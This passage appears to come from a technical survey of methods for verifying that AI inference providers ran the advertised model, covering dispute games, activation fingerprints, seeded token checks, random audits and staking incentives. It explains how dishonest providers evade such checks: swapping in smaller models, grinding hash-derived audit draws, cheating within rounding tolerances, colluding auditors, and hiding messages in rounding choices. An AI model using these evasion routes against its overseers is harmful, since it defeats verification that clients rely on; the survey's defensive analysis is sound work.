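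TAO's tests covered only the prediction of one next token, so it is also unclear how well it handles whole replies from a language model. For these, Yao and colleagues suggest first finding the disputed token and then the disputed operator. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so they propose a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the token that comes first in a list. But this works only if the same cases count as near-ties in every honest run. If the rule applies to gaps below 0.01, one run may measure a gap of 0.0099 and another 0.0101, and the two could still pick different tokens.

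### Test results and the meaning of zero

The tests used four models: the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. The measurements for the thresholds came from four types of Nvidia GPU (A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000).

TAO's deterministic software settings made Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower in normal operation. This compares two FP32 runs, so it does not include the speed a commercial service would lose by switching from a 16-bit format to FP32.

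With two slices per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes of extra work. This is roughly as expected, because the challenger reruns half the model, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total varies because some operators need much more computation than others. For BERT-large, using 12 slices reduced the rounds from 11 to about three. On an Ethereum test network, each dispute used about 2 million units of gas, compared with 226,000 for an undisputed result.

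For the two language models, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated bounds. The outputs of Qwen3-8B's operators typically differed by 0.000001 to 0.00001 between GPUs, while the calculated bounds were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. For ResNet-152, the measured thresholds and calculated bounds were similar in size. Differences between GPUs did not grow steadily from the first operators to the last, so honest errors did not appear to accumulate within one forward pass.

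Yao and colleagues then tested three of the models (all but Stable Diffusion) for false accusations and deliberate alterations. None of the 1,000 honest computations they ran per model led to a dispute. No deliberate alteration succeeded under the measured thresholds, but up to 2.4% succeeded under the probabilistic version of the calculated bound. This looser check alone is therefore not enough for a language model, so TAO needs the committee.

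Finding no false accusations in 1,000 runs rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would still produce none about 5% of the time. At that rate, an honest provider that went through 1,000 checks would have a 95% chance of being falsely accused at least once. The limit applies only to the GPUs and software tested and to similar inputs.

The failed alterations are weaker evidence, even though there were 1,250 attempts per model. The attempts used only 250 different inputs, so they were not independent. More importantly, a real cheat doesn't choose a method at random. The result shows that one well-designed method failed on these models, but a better one might succeed.

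### Cheating within the tolerance

Some errors are no larger than the differences between honest computations, so no threshold can separate the two. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, showed this for models that store weights and intermediate values as 8-bit integers. The large sums in these models are exact, so two honest kernels can differ only in the last stage, where they scale the result and round it to BF16. Using data from 196 layers of a small Qwen3 model, Chen introduced five kinds of mistake into this stage, such as rounding twice.

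Four of the five mistakes went undetected in every test. The tolerance was one BF16 step (the gap between neighbouring numbers in that format), the smallest that allows any honest difference. None of the mistakes moved a result by more than one step. Giving the two kernels different inputs moved results by up to tens of thousands of steps.

Chen's solution is to return to exact equality by making all the scaling factors powers of two. Multiplying by them then causes no rounding, and the order no longer matters. With this change, two common kernels matched exactly in all 196 layers, compared with 8 before. It barely affected quality, making models of three sizes between 0.28% better and 0.48% worse at predicting text. But Chen tested it on only one type of GPU.

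An error as small as ordinary rounding error will rarely change an answer, but it could matter more if a provider chooses it deliberately. Cankaya worries that a provider could hide messages in its choice among acceptable outputs, or run extra computations and pass off their effect on rounding as noise. Statistical checks can limit how much a provider hides this way but cannot stop it entirely. This is a serious concern for an agreement between rival states, though probably not for most people who buy answers from a chatbot.

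Tolerances are riskier in training because each step builds on the last. Gensyn, which sells a system based on exact matches, argues that small differences between honest runs grow into large ones, so comparing approximate fingerprints fails. A checker can stop honest differences from growing by restarting each step from the provider's own state, but a dishonest provider can then add a small deviation at every step. Over 10,000 steps, deviations just below the limit could add up to nearly 10,000 times the limit if they were all in the same direction.

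*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses this by having a trusted chip recompute secretly chosen steps of a training run done on an ordinary GPU. The chip adds every deviation it finds, including the tolerated ones, to a running total with a fixed limit. Because the GPU's owner does not know which steps will be checked, the recorded deviations give a high-probability bound on the total deviation over the whole run. The checker still has to set the limit, and the method relies on the trusted hardware that dispute protocols were meant to avoid.

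The basic difficulty with a tolerance is that someone has to choose it, and the choice determines which bugs can be detected. *RESOLVE* (2026) makes this point about testing GPU kernels, and avoids needing a numerical tolerance by proving that two kernels approximate the same calculation on real numbers. Such a proof can show that a kernel is correct, but not that a provider ran it.

### Fingerprints of internal values

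A client who only wants to know whether a provider ran the right model may not need a dispute game. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal values with each reply. Most of the team work at the AI company Prime Intellect.

The fingerprint comes from the last layer's activations, the numbers from which the model computes its logits. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them per token. Rounding affects the small ones most, because they often arise when two large numbers nearly cancel, so TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the positions and values of these activations and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic. The polynomial's coefficients and one extra number take up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations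 of 32 tokens.

The checker processes the prompt and the finished reply in one pass, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to get the provider's values. In BF16, TOPLOC accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the mantissas (the numbers' digits) differ by a mean of at most 10 units and a median of at most 8.

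In the tests, honest runs had at most 28 differing exponents, even with different GPUs and attention kernels. Runs with a hidden instruction added to the prompt had at least 67, and runs with a substituted model had at least 125. TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at these same error statistics, so the result is weak evidence of how TOPLOC would perform on new hardware or models.

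They also acknowledge that small changes are harder to catch. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was narrow, and slightly fine-tuned weights or minor prompt changes might pass. A more fundamental gap is that a fingerprint does not show which model wrote the text. A provider can have a small model write the reply, run the large model over it once, and send a valid fingerprint. Running the large model over existing text costs several times less than generating the text with it, so the provider could still save more than half the expense.

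### Checking tokens against a shared seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Their main method, Token-DiFR, requires the provider to use a random seed that the checker knows. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total,

z_i = logit_i + T · g_i,

where T is the temperature and the seed determines the noise g_i. The checker recomputes these totals in one pass over the finished reply. If its own top token is the one the provider sent, the score for that position is 0. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two totals. Suppose the checker's top token has a total of 15.30. If the provider's token has 15.28, the gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. If it has 11.30, rounding is a poor explanation.

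More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. But a cheaper version of the same model also matches on most tokens, often over 95%, so the checker has to average scores over many tokens. The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models, when the honest runs came from different GPUs. The figures measure how well the scores separate cheating from honest batches at settings where fewer than 1% of honest batches are flagged as cheating. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

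| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored attention values cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's main figure is a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but this score does not limit false accusations to 1%. With that limit, the checker needs about 1,000 tokens. The checker did not detect the small temperature change even with 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand were enough when it used the same GPU and software as the provider.

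A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values as TOPLOC does, but compresses them with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distance between two sets of numbers. With the same limit on false accusations, it detected 4-bit weights perfectly from four tokens. It matched the accuracy of TOPLOC's fingerprints with 25–75% less data, but it has the same weakness against a small model that writes the text.

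Someone still has to decide which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the differences were as large as those from cutting the stored attention values to 8 bits. They left these runs out of the honest baseline, so a provider who used Hugging Face's software in good faith could appear to be cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens per provider at temperature 0, where no seed is necessary. Groq's scores were close to those of the unmodified 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their gap. A test at temperature 0 cannot rule out fraud, because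 a provider could be honest at that temperature and cheat at others.

These methods require the model's weights, so clients cannot use them on closed models. Like other statistical tests, they are also a poor basis for confiscating a provider's deposit, especially if the evidence is a single suspicious token. In some honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker's settings would have ruled out about one in a thousand of the provider's tokens. If such tokens occur independently, an honest reply of 500 tokens has about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

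## Random audits and what they can catch

Checking every result, whether by an exact rerun, a comparison within a tolerance or a fingerprint, would add a lot to the client's bill. The client can instead audit a few results at random, but how much it learns about the rest depends mostly on how often the provider cheats.

### The detection formula

Suppose a provider cheats on a share q of its requests, and one check exposes a cheat with probability d (1 minus the miss rate ε1). An auditor who checks one random request catches the provider with probability qd. The chance that N independent audits all miss is therefore

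(1 − qd)^N.

For a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qd) ≈ 3 / (qd).

| Share of requests with cheating (q) | Chance that one check exposes a cheat (d) | Audits for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 29,956 |

Even a check that misses 99 cheats out of 100 is useful if the auditor can repeat it a few thousand times.

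The total number of requests does not appear in the formula. As in an opinion poll, the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the population. An auditor needs 299 perfect checks to expose cheating on 1% of requests, whether the provider serves a hundred thousand requests or a billion. Slightly fewer checks are needed when there are very few requests. For example, 258 are enough if 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

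This works only against a provider who cheats on a fixed share of requests. A provider who returns a single wrong answer goes undetected with probability 1 − p, where p is the audit rate, even if every check is perfect. With 299 audits among 10 million requests, p is about 0.003%, so the provider goes undetected 99.997% of the time. If it returns 100 wrong answers, the auditor has about a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. To catch a single wrong answer with 95% probability, the auditor would have to check 95% of all requests.

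A clean record also doesn't rule out thousands of wrong answers. A provider who gave 10,000 wrong answers among those 10 million would pass all 299 audits 74% of the time.

False accusations add up in the same way. If the false-accusation rate ε2 is 1%, an honest provider has a 95% chance of being accused at least once in 299 audits, the same as the chance of catching a provider who cheats on 1% of requests.

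### Keeping the provider in the dark

The formula assumes that the provider treats audited requests like any others. If the provider recognises a share r of the audits and answers those honestly, each audit catches it with probability (1 − r)qd. Recognising half of the audits doubles the number of audits needed, and recognising all of them makes auditing useless. An auditor who sends test requests therefore has to look like an ordinary customer, which rules out sending well-known benchmark questions from one account. The auditor can instead pick from genuine requests after the provider has replied. The provider then can't recognise audits when it answers, but the auditor sees clients' prompts.

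The provider must also commit to its result before the auditor chooses what to check. Otherwise the provider could wait to learn what will be checked and do only that part honestly.

Lim and Yong (2026) showed on their own system, in *Seal, Then Sample*, that this order is easy to get wrong. They work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the system in an inference network. The system splits one run of a model into chunks. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, then proves a few randomly chosen chunks correct. To save a message, the software can derive the random choice from a hash of the provider's own commitments. But a dishonest provider can then put in a false value, compute which chunks the hash selects, and keep changing the value until the selection misses the false chunks.

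In a test on the small language model GPT-2, two of 25 chunks were false and the hash selected ten to check. A fair draw would have included at least one false chunk 65% of the time. The cheat needed three attempts on average to get a selection that avoided both. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds because it didn't require rerunning the model.

The random choice must therefore come from outside the provider, after the commitment. The auditor can supply a random number, or both sides can use a public source of randomness at a time fixed in advance. The provider must be allowed only one commitment per request, since with several it could keep one whose errors the draw missed. Refusing to answer after the draw must also count as some kind of failure, or the provider could refuse whenever the draw would expose an error.

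### IMMACULATE

IMMACULATE (Guo et al., February 2026) applies random audits to closed models. The auditor does not have the model's weights and cannot rerun the computation, so the provider has to prove that it was done correctly. Proving this for every reply would be far too slow, so the provider does it only for the few replies that the auditor selects.

1. **Setup.** The provider publishes a hash of the model's full-precision weights.
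2. **Ordinary service.** The provider runs the model as usual, for example in BF16, and records the logits behind each token. With every reply and token count, it sends a hash of this record. The record takes up about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete it if nobody asks for an audit within a set time.
3. **Audit.** The auditor sends requests like any other user. Once the reply and the hash have arrived, the auditor reveals its identity and asks for a proof.
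4. **Proof.** The provider reruns the request at full precision. It proves that the tokens follow from the recorded logits, that the reply and token count match the record, and that the new logits come from the committed model. The proof also gives the distances between the recorded logits and the new ones.

The rerun uses the same tokens as the original reply, so that a flipped token cannot spoil the comparison. At each position, the software turns both sets of logits into probabilities, p_i and p*_i, and calculates their total variation distance,

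TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p*_i|.

If the recorded logits give two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and full precision gives 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. Guo and colleagues call the spread of these distances over all positions the logit distance distribution. Rounding alone rarely produces large distances, but cheaper models often do. The table shows the share of positions with a distance above 0.1.

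| Advertised model | Honest BF16 | Weights and arithmetic cut to 8 bits (FP8) | Smaller model substituted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |

The auditor flags a reply if too many of its positions have a large distance. Guo and colleagues set strict thresholds to protect honest providers, so much of the cheating goes unflagged. Across four models and three sets of questions, the auditor flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of FP8 replies. It flagged 42% to 99% of replies from a substituted smaller model.

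With d as low as 1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 audits to catch a provider who cheats on 10% of requests, if one flag is enough to condemn the provider. Guo and colleagues instead suggest making 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flags. This provider would get three flags a day on average, so it would exceed the limit on only 35% of days, and reaching 95% confidence would take a week. An auditor who pooled the results over several days and kept the three-flag limit would need about 7,750 audits.

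Guo and colleagues calculate that an honest provider's daily risk of rejection is below one in ten million. This assumes that the auditor falsely flags at most 0.001% of honest replies. It flagged none of the few thousand honest replies in the tests, which rules out only rates above about 0.1%. The researchers estimated the 0.001% figure by fitting a statistical model of rare events to the tail of the honest distances. If the true rate were 0.1%, the auditor would reject an honest provider on 35% of days, as often as it would reject the cheat. The auditor would need many more honest replies from the actual service before relying on this limit.

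Recording and hashing the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. For this proof, the prototype runs the check on an ordinary processor inside a trusted execution environment instead of using cryptography to prove the result, so the client has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

Since the number of audits does not depend on traffic, auditing adds relatively little work for a large service. At 900 times the normal running time, 3,000 audits take as long as 2.7 million requests. That is 0.27% of the daily workload of a service with a billion requests a day, but 2.7 times the daily workload of a service with a million.

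The proof also covers the token count, because invented tokens would add steps to the record that the committed model would not have taken. Guo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this but did not test it.

However, a hash of secret weights commits the provider to particular weights without showing that they belong to the advertised model, a limitation Lim and Yong acknowledge in their own system. A provider could commit to a smaller model on the first day and pass every audit.

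### Checking part of one computation

An auditor can also save work by checking only part of each selected computation, which lowers d in the formula. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, and the auditor then asks it to open or prove a few.

Lim and Yong's protocol, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks. The provider always proves the first and last, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. It also proves s random chunks out of the other M = 161. If b of these are false, the draw misses them all with probability

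C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s chunks from M.

In the test, s was 3. If only one of the 161 chunks is false, the chance of finding it is 3/161, or about 1.9% per request. An auditor would need 160 audits to be 95% confident of catching a provider that cheated this way on every request, and about 1,600 if it cheated on 10%. Plain sampling has this weakness because it lacks the encoding used in a full cryptographic proof. That encoding takes a lot of computation, but it spreads one false step over many places, so a few random checks will find it.

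The number of false chunks depends on the provider's motive. A provider who skips half of the chunks to save work leaves about 80 false ones, and three random checks find at least one 87% of the time. A provider who only wants to change the answer can do almost all the work honestly and falsify a single boundary, which makes two chunks false. The same three checks then find a false chunk only 3.7% of the time.

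The protocol is still far too slow for a real service. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, committing to all 47 chunks and proving seven took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for proving all of them. With Llama 2 70B, limited to eight tokens, computing the result in whole numbers took 13.5 hours, and committing and proving five chunks took 21 minutes. Checking the proof then took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Using whole numbers also changes the model somewhat. For TinyLlama, the whole-number version and the original had the same most likely next token at only 85% of positions.

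To reduce the time per request, Lim and Yong combine several requests in one proof. Twelve requests took 182 seconds together, compared with 99 seconds for one alone. But all twelve share one random draw, so they count as one audit in the detection formula.

The auditor could also concentrate on the layers that matter most. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) rank a model's layers by a statistical property of their weights that tends to indicate a strong influence on the output. In their tests, choosing layers this way covered up to 75% more of the attacked layers than other methods. But a provider who knows the ranking can cheat in a layer the auditor never checks.

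They therefore mix in chance. After the provider has committed, the auditor uses the preferred layers with probability γ and a random selection otherwise. If γ is 80% and a random selection covers a tenth of the layers, the auditor still checks every layer at least 2% of the time. Within a chosen layer, it samples k numbers and recomputes them. If a share ρ of the layer's numbers is wrong by more than the tolerance, and the auditor chooses the layer with probability p_ℓ, it detects the cheat with a probability of at least

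p_ℓ · [1 − (1 − ρ)^k],

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. With p_ℓ = 2% and k = 60, this is 1.9% if one number in 20 is wrong, but only 0.03% if one in 4,096 is.

With a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the method added 0.97% to the provider's running time and took the checker 12 milliseconds without a GPU. It detected 96% of the test attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC's fingerprints. The researchers designed these attacks, so the 96% doesn't apply to a provider who alters as few numbers as possible.

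Anchuri and colleagues check individual neurons, the units whose activations make up each layer. The provider commits to all the activations. The auditor picks a random neuron in the output layer and recomputes its activation from the correct weights and the claimed activations of the neurons that feed into it. The auditor then repeats the check on a random one of those neurons and continues back to the input. This path always passes through the later layers, where two models often mainly differ, and ends at an input that the provider cannot change. Checking a single neuron chosen at random from the whole network would be a poor test because it could miss those layers.

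With this method, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit for Llama 2 7B, and the checker needed 12.4 milliseconds to verify a 3.4-megabyte proof. A full cryptographic proof with an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on the same machine, though it was only 183 kilobytes long. Half of the 3.4-megabyte proof is model weights, so a company with a secret model would reveal a little of it in every audit.

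The formal guarantee covers only a provider who runs a different model and commits to what that model actually computed. In the experiments, the test distinguished Llama 2 7B from its chat version, although their weights differ by only about 5%. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would pass the test, but failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths.

A more careful cheat could change a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/4,096, so the auditor would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total 42 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. They recommend the method for repeated audits and for providers who face penalties, where a low chance of detection on each request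 may be enough.

### Why checking a text is faster than writing it

An auditor who has the weights can read a finished reply in one pass, which is faster than writing it. To write each token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, and it can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one. A model with 7.6 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 15 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 1.8 terabytes a second needs about 8 milliseconds to read them all, so writing 128 tokens takes at least a second. The arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time. When the reply is already known, the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all the tokens together.

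Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the company Gradient, use this in *VeriLLM* to check replies on a decentralised network. They put the cost of a check at about 1% of the cost of inference, but "cost" could refer to arithmetic, time or money, and the percentage is different for each.

As a figure for arithmetic it is wrong. Wang and colleagues derive it from the ratio

T_prompt / (T_prompt + T_output) = 0.01,

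where the two terms are the lengths of the prompt and the reply in tokens, and describe the result as the share of inference compute. By this formula, a check would cost 1% only if the reply were 99 times as long as the prompt. In their own test, with a prompt of 512 tokens and a reply of 128, the formula gives 80%. More importantly, the checker has to process the reply as well as the prompt, and each token takes roughly the same arithmetic either way. A complete check therefore needs about 100% of the original arithmetic.

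The 1% figure is roughly the right size for time. In the same test, the provider took 1,278 milliseconds and the check took 33, which is 2.6% as long. The accompanying text gives 0.78%, which does not follow from these measurements. That figure may refer to the overhead of hashing and signatures, which Wang and colleagues report elsewhere as 0.80%.

The ratio varies greatly with the lengths of the prompt and the reply. The two measurements imply about 0.05 milliseconds to read a token and 9.8 milliseconds to write one, if reading time grows in proportion to length. The table applies these rates to other cases.

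| Prompt (tokens) | Reply (tokens) | Time to check, as a share of the original time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 512 | 128 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 35% |

So the 1% claim holds when the reply is at least slightly longer than the prompt. Wang and colleagues say the advantage grows in tasks with long contexts, which is true when the replies are long. But when the provider writes a short summary of a long document, most of its work is reading, and the checker has to repeat all of that reading.

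A check is likely to cost more money than these percentages suggest, because a busy server writes replies for many users at once and loads the weights only once per step for all of them. If 32 users shared each step and the step took no longer, one user's share of the writing time in VeriLLM's test would fall from about 1,250 milliseconds to 39. Processing the prompt would still take about 26 milliseconds, because that work already keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. In that case, a check of 33 milliseconds would cost about half as much as the original reply. VeriLLM also has several verifiers check each reply, and the client pays for all of them.

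VeriLLM accepts results within a tolerance because a one-pass check does not reproduce the provider's exact numbers. With the thresholds Wang and colleagues chose, the comparison missed 0.15% of attacks in their tests and rejected 1.9% of honest runs.

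## Penalties and audit rates that deter cheating in one round

An auditor who checks only a few results misses most individual cheats, so the penalty for the cheats it does catch has to outweigh the savings from all of them. Suppose that cheating on one request saves Δ, that an auditor checks each request with probability p, and that a provider who fails a check loses a penalty F. On average, cheating gains Δ and costs pF, so it doesn't pay if

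pF ≥ Δ.

If cheating saves half a cent and the auditor checks 1% of requests, the penalty F must be at least 50 cents. A penalty ten times as large allows a tenth as many audits. The condition treats each request as a single round in which the provider has its whole stake to lose, so it ignores stakes that shrink after each penalty.

### Fines for paid contractors

In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008), Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues worked out conditions of this kind for projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of alien life. The volunteers earned only points, yet somebody released a modified program that returned made-up results without doing any computing.

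In their model, a client pays a fee R for each job and fines any provider it catches with a wrong answer. A cheat keeps the fee only if the client doesn't catch it, so its average profit is

(1 − p)R − pF − C′,

where C′ is the cost of producing the wrong answer. The client does not know C′, so Belenkiy and colleagues choose a fine that makes this profit zero or less even if cheating costs nothing:

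F/R ≥ (1 − p)/p.

If the client audits 1% of jobs and assumes that the provider saves the whole fee by cheating, the fine has to be 99 times the fee. This assumption makes the fine larger than necessary, but the client needs to know only its own prices to set it.

A cheat can also be right by luck. In a search for alien signals, someone who always reports finding none is almost never wrong. If a guess is right 99% of the time and the client checks 10% of jobs, the client catches the guesser on only 0.1% of jobs, so the fine has to be 999 times the fee to deter guessing. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore require a hash of all the intermediate results, which nobody can guess, and the fine can then be as low as ten times the fee. An auditor who compares only final answers has the same problem with language models, since a cheat who runs a small model in place of a large one will often get the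 same answer to a yes-or-no question.

Fines have less effect on a provider that wants to cause harm and is content to break even, because it can pay them out of what it earns from honest work. Belenkiy and colleagues show that, ignoring the cost of that work, such a provider can afford to give wrong answers on at most a share R/(p(R + F)) of its jobs, where R is the fee per job, p is the audit rate and F is the fine. With 1% audits, that share is 100% if the fine is 99 times the fee, and still 20% if it is 499 times the fee. Much larger fines would keep out honest providers that can't afford the deposit.

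The condition pF ≥ Δ also appears in inspection games, in which one player decides whether to obey a rule and another decides whether to pay to check. Checking wastes money if the first player always obeys, but that player profits from cheating if there are no checks. In equilibrium, both players therefore act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.

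Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, use such a game to criticise opML. They suppose computing a result costs 1, the fee is 1.2, the penalty is 150, and a checker who catches a cheat profits by 100. The provider is indifferent between cheating and computing honestly when the checker checks 1/(150 + 1.2) of the time, or 0.66%. The checker is indifferent between checking and not checking when the provider cheats 1/(100 + 1) of the time, or 0.99%. Almost all of this cheating goes undetected, so about one answer in a hundred is wrong.

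If a checker could commit in advance to checking 0.7% of the time, honesty would be the provider's best choice. The checker in the game checks at almost the same rate but can't commit to it. Zhang and Wang's protocol therefore fixes the audit rate in its rules. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) had proposed a similar contract for databases, in which the owner occasionally also sends a query to a second server and fines servers that cheat. If the owner duplicates a small share α of queries, it pays on average 1 + α times the price of a single computation per query.

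### Proof of Sampling and spML

Zhang and Wang developed Proof of Sampling at Hyperbolic, a company that promotes decentralised AI inference. The protocol has four steps:

1. The protocol picks a provider at random. The provider computes the result without knowing whether anyone will check it.
2. With probability p, the protocol also picks n auditors at random. Each computes the result independently and reports it.
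3. If all the results match, the provider receives R_A and the auditors share R_V equally.
4. If they don't match, an arbitration process decides who was honest. The honest parties get paid, with the honest auditors sharing R_V among themselves, and each dishonest party loses F.

The version for inference, spML, uses one auditor. The client compares hashes of the provider's and auditor's outputs, and if they differ, all the nodes in the network vote on who cheated. A verdict needs two-thirds of the votes. According to Hyperbolic (2024), the auditor can't copy the provider's work because each sends its output directly to the client.

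In Proof of Sampling, auditors report a result of their own, so an auditor who skips the work has nothing to report. If checkers instead reported only "success" or "fail", they could always report "success" without checking. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that with such reports, if honest work always passes and checking costs something, there is no pure equilibrium (one without random choices) in which provider and checker are both honest.

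Zhang and Wang make three assumptions. Two results match only if both parties are honest or they are colluding. Everyone would rather do the work and get paid than lose the penalty. And the provider controls at most a share r of the nodes. Their Theorem 1 then states that honesty is the provider's dominant strategy if and only if

R_A + pF − (1 − p)U_1 − C + (1 − r^n − (1 − r)^n)pC > p · r^n · (U_2 + F − R_V).

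Here C is the cost of the computation, U_1 is what a cheater earns if there is no audit, and U_2 is what it earns if all the auditors collude with it.

The formula is much simpler for spML, where there is one auditor and every fee is R. The table shows what the provider and any accomplice earn together. An accomplice can copy the provider's answer, so it has no computing cost.

| Event | Probability | Profit if honest | Profit if cheating |
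| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | 1 − p | R − C | R |
| The auditor is an accomplice | pr | 2R − C | 2R |
| The auditor is independent | p(1 − r) | R − C | −F |

Cheating always saves C, but if the auditor is independent, the cheat loses both the fee and the penalty. Honesty therefore pays better if p(1 − r)(R + F) > C, which gives

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + F)).

With C = 1, R = 1.2, F = 100 and r = 0.1, the protocol has to audit 1.1% of requests. If the penalty F is only 10, the rate rises to 9.9%. Zhang and Wang use a penalty of 150, get a rate of 0.735%, and conclude that less than 1% extra computing is enough to prevent fraud completely if all nodes are rational.

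Using several auditors makes it less likely that all of them are accomplices, but using one auditor more often takes less computation. If half of all nodes collude and F is 100, a single auditor has to check 2.0% of requests. With two auditors and the same fee for each, the theorem requires auditing only 1.3% of requests, but each audit takes two computations, so the extra work is 2.6%.

### When a wrong answer is worth more than the fee

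The theorem allows U_1 and U_2 to be any amount, but Zhang and Wang's rule for spML sets them to R and 2R. It thus assumes that a cheat gains nothing beyond the fees. If the wrong answer is also worth G to the cheat outside the transaction, U_1 becomes R + G and U_2 becomes 2R + G, and the rule changes to

p > (C + G) / ((1 − r)(R + F + G)).

This version assumes that a caught cheat loses the outside gain. Often it would not. In spML, the client receives the answer before the protocol decides whether to audit, and Zhang and Wang say the client need not wait for the outcome because the equilibrium already makes the answer trustworthy. If the client makes a trade on the strength of a false answer, a later penalty doesn't undo the trade. When the cheat keeps G in every case, the rule is

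p > (C + G) / ((1 − r)(R + F)).

The table gives the audit rate each rule requires, again with C = 1, R = 1.2, F = 100 and r = 0.1.

| Outside gain G | Caught cheat loses G | Caught cheat keeps G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 56% | Impossible (111%) |
| 1,000 | Impossible (101%) | Impossible (1,099%) |

If a computation costs one cent, G = 1,000 is only ten dollars. Even auditing every request would not deter a cheater who could gain that much, because one auditor in ten is an accomplice and the penalty is only a dollar.

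A larger stake can solve this. If the audit rate is 1% and a provider caught cheating loses G, the penalty would have to be about 110,000 times the cost of the computation, or $1,100 for a one-cent answer. Some providers could afford that, but the client would have to know roughly how much a wrong answer could be worth to someone else and choose a provider with a large enough stake, because a stake based on the price of the computation does not give this protection.

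Other designs also leave out the outside gain. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a training scheme in which the verifier checks random stages, and explicitly guarantees only that an attacker can't profit by saving computing costs. Yao and colleagues consider targeted cheating in TAO but dismiss it, arguing that an effective attack would cost far more than the fee. Their formula for the cheat's profit is the fee minus the cost of the attack, so it overlooks that a cheat whose outside gain exceeds that cost would still profit.

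*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a peer-to-peer inference system in which a provider's unpaid earnings serve as its stake. Each payment waits for W days, and a provider caught cheating loses everything still waiting. If it does λ jobs a day, an audit exposes a cheat with probability d, and cheating gains a share γ of the fee, the required audit rate is

p ≥ γ / (dλW).

The model cautiously sets γ = 1, because cheating can't save more than the fee if honest work is profitable. A provider that does 1,000 jobs a day and waits a week for payment needs a perfect check on only one job in 7,000, or one a week. The number of audits per week doesn't depend on the provider's workload, because its unpaid earnings grow in proportion to the number of jobs. But a single wrong answer worth more than 7,000 fees would be profitable even if an audit were certain, and a new provider has no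 unpaid earnings to lose.

### Wrong answers that match

Zhang and Wang's first assumption, that independent wrong answers never match, is plausible for random errors but much less so for their own example of fraud, in which a provider replaces Llama 2 70B with the 13B version. Their protocol uses fixed-point or software floating-point arithmetic and gives the provider and the auditor the same random seed, so that honest results agree exactly. But two runs of the same smaller model will also agree exactly, so the equilibrium in which everyone cheats is still possible.

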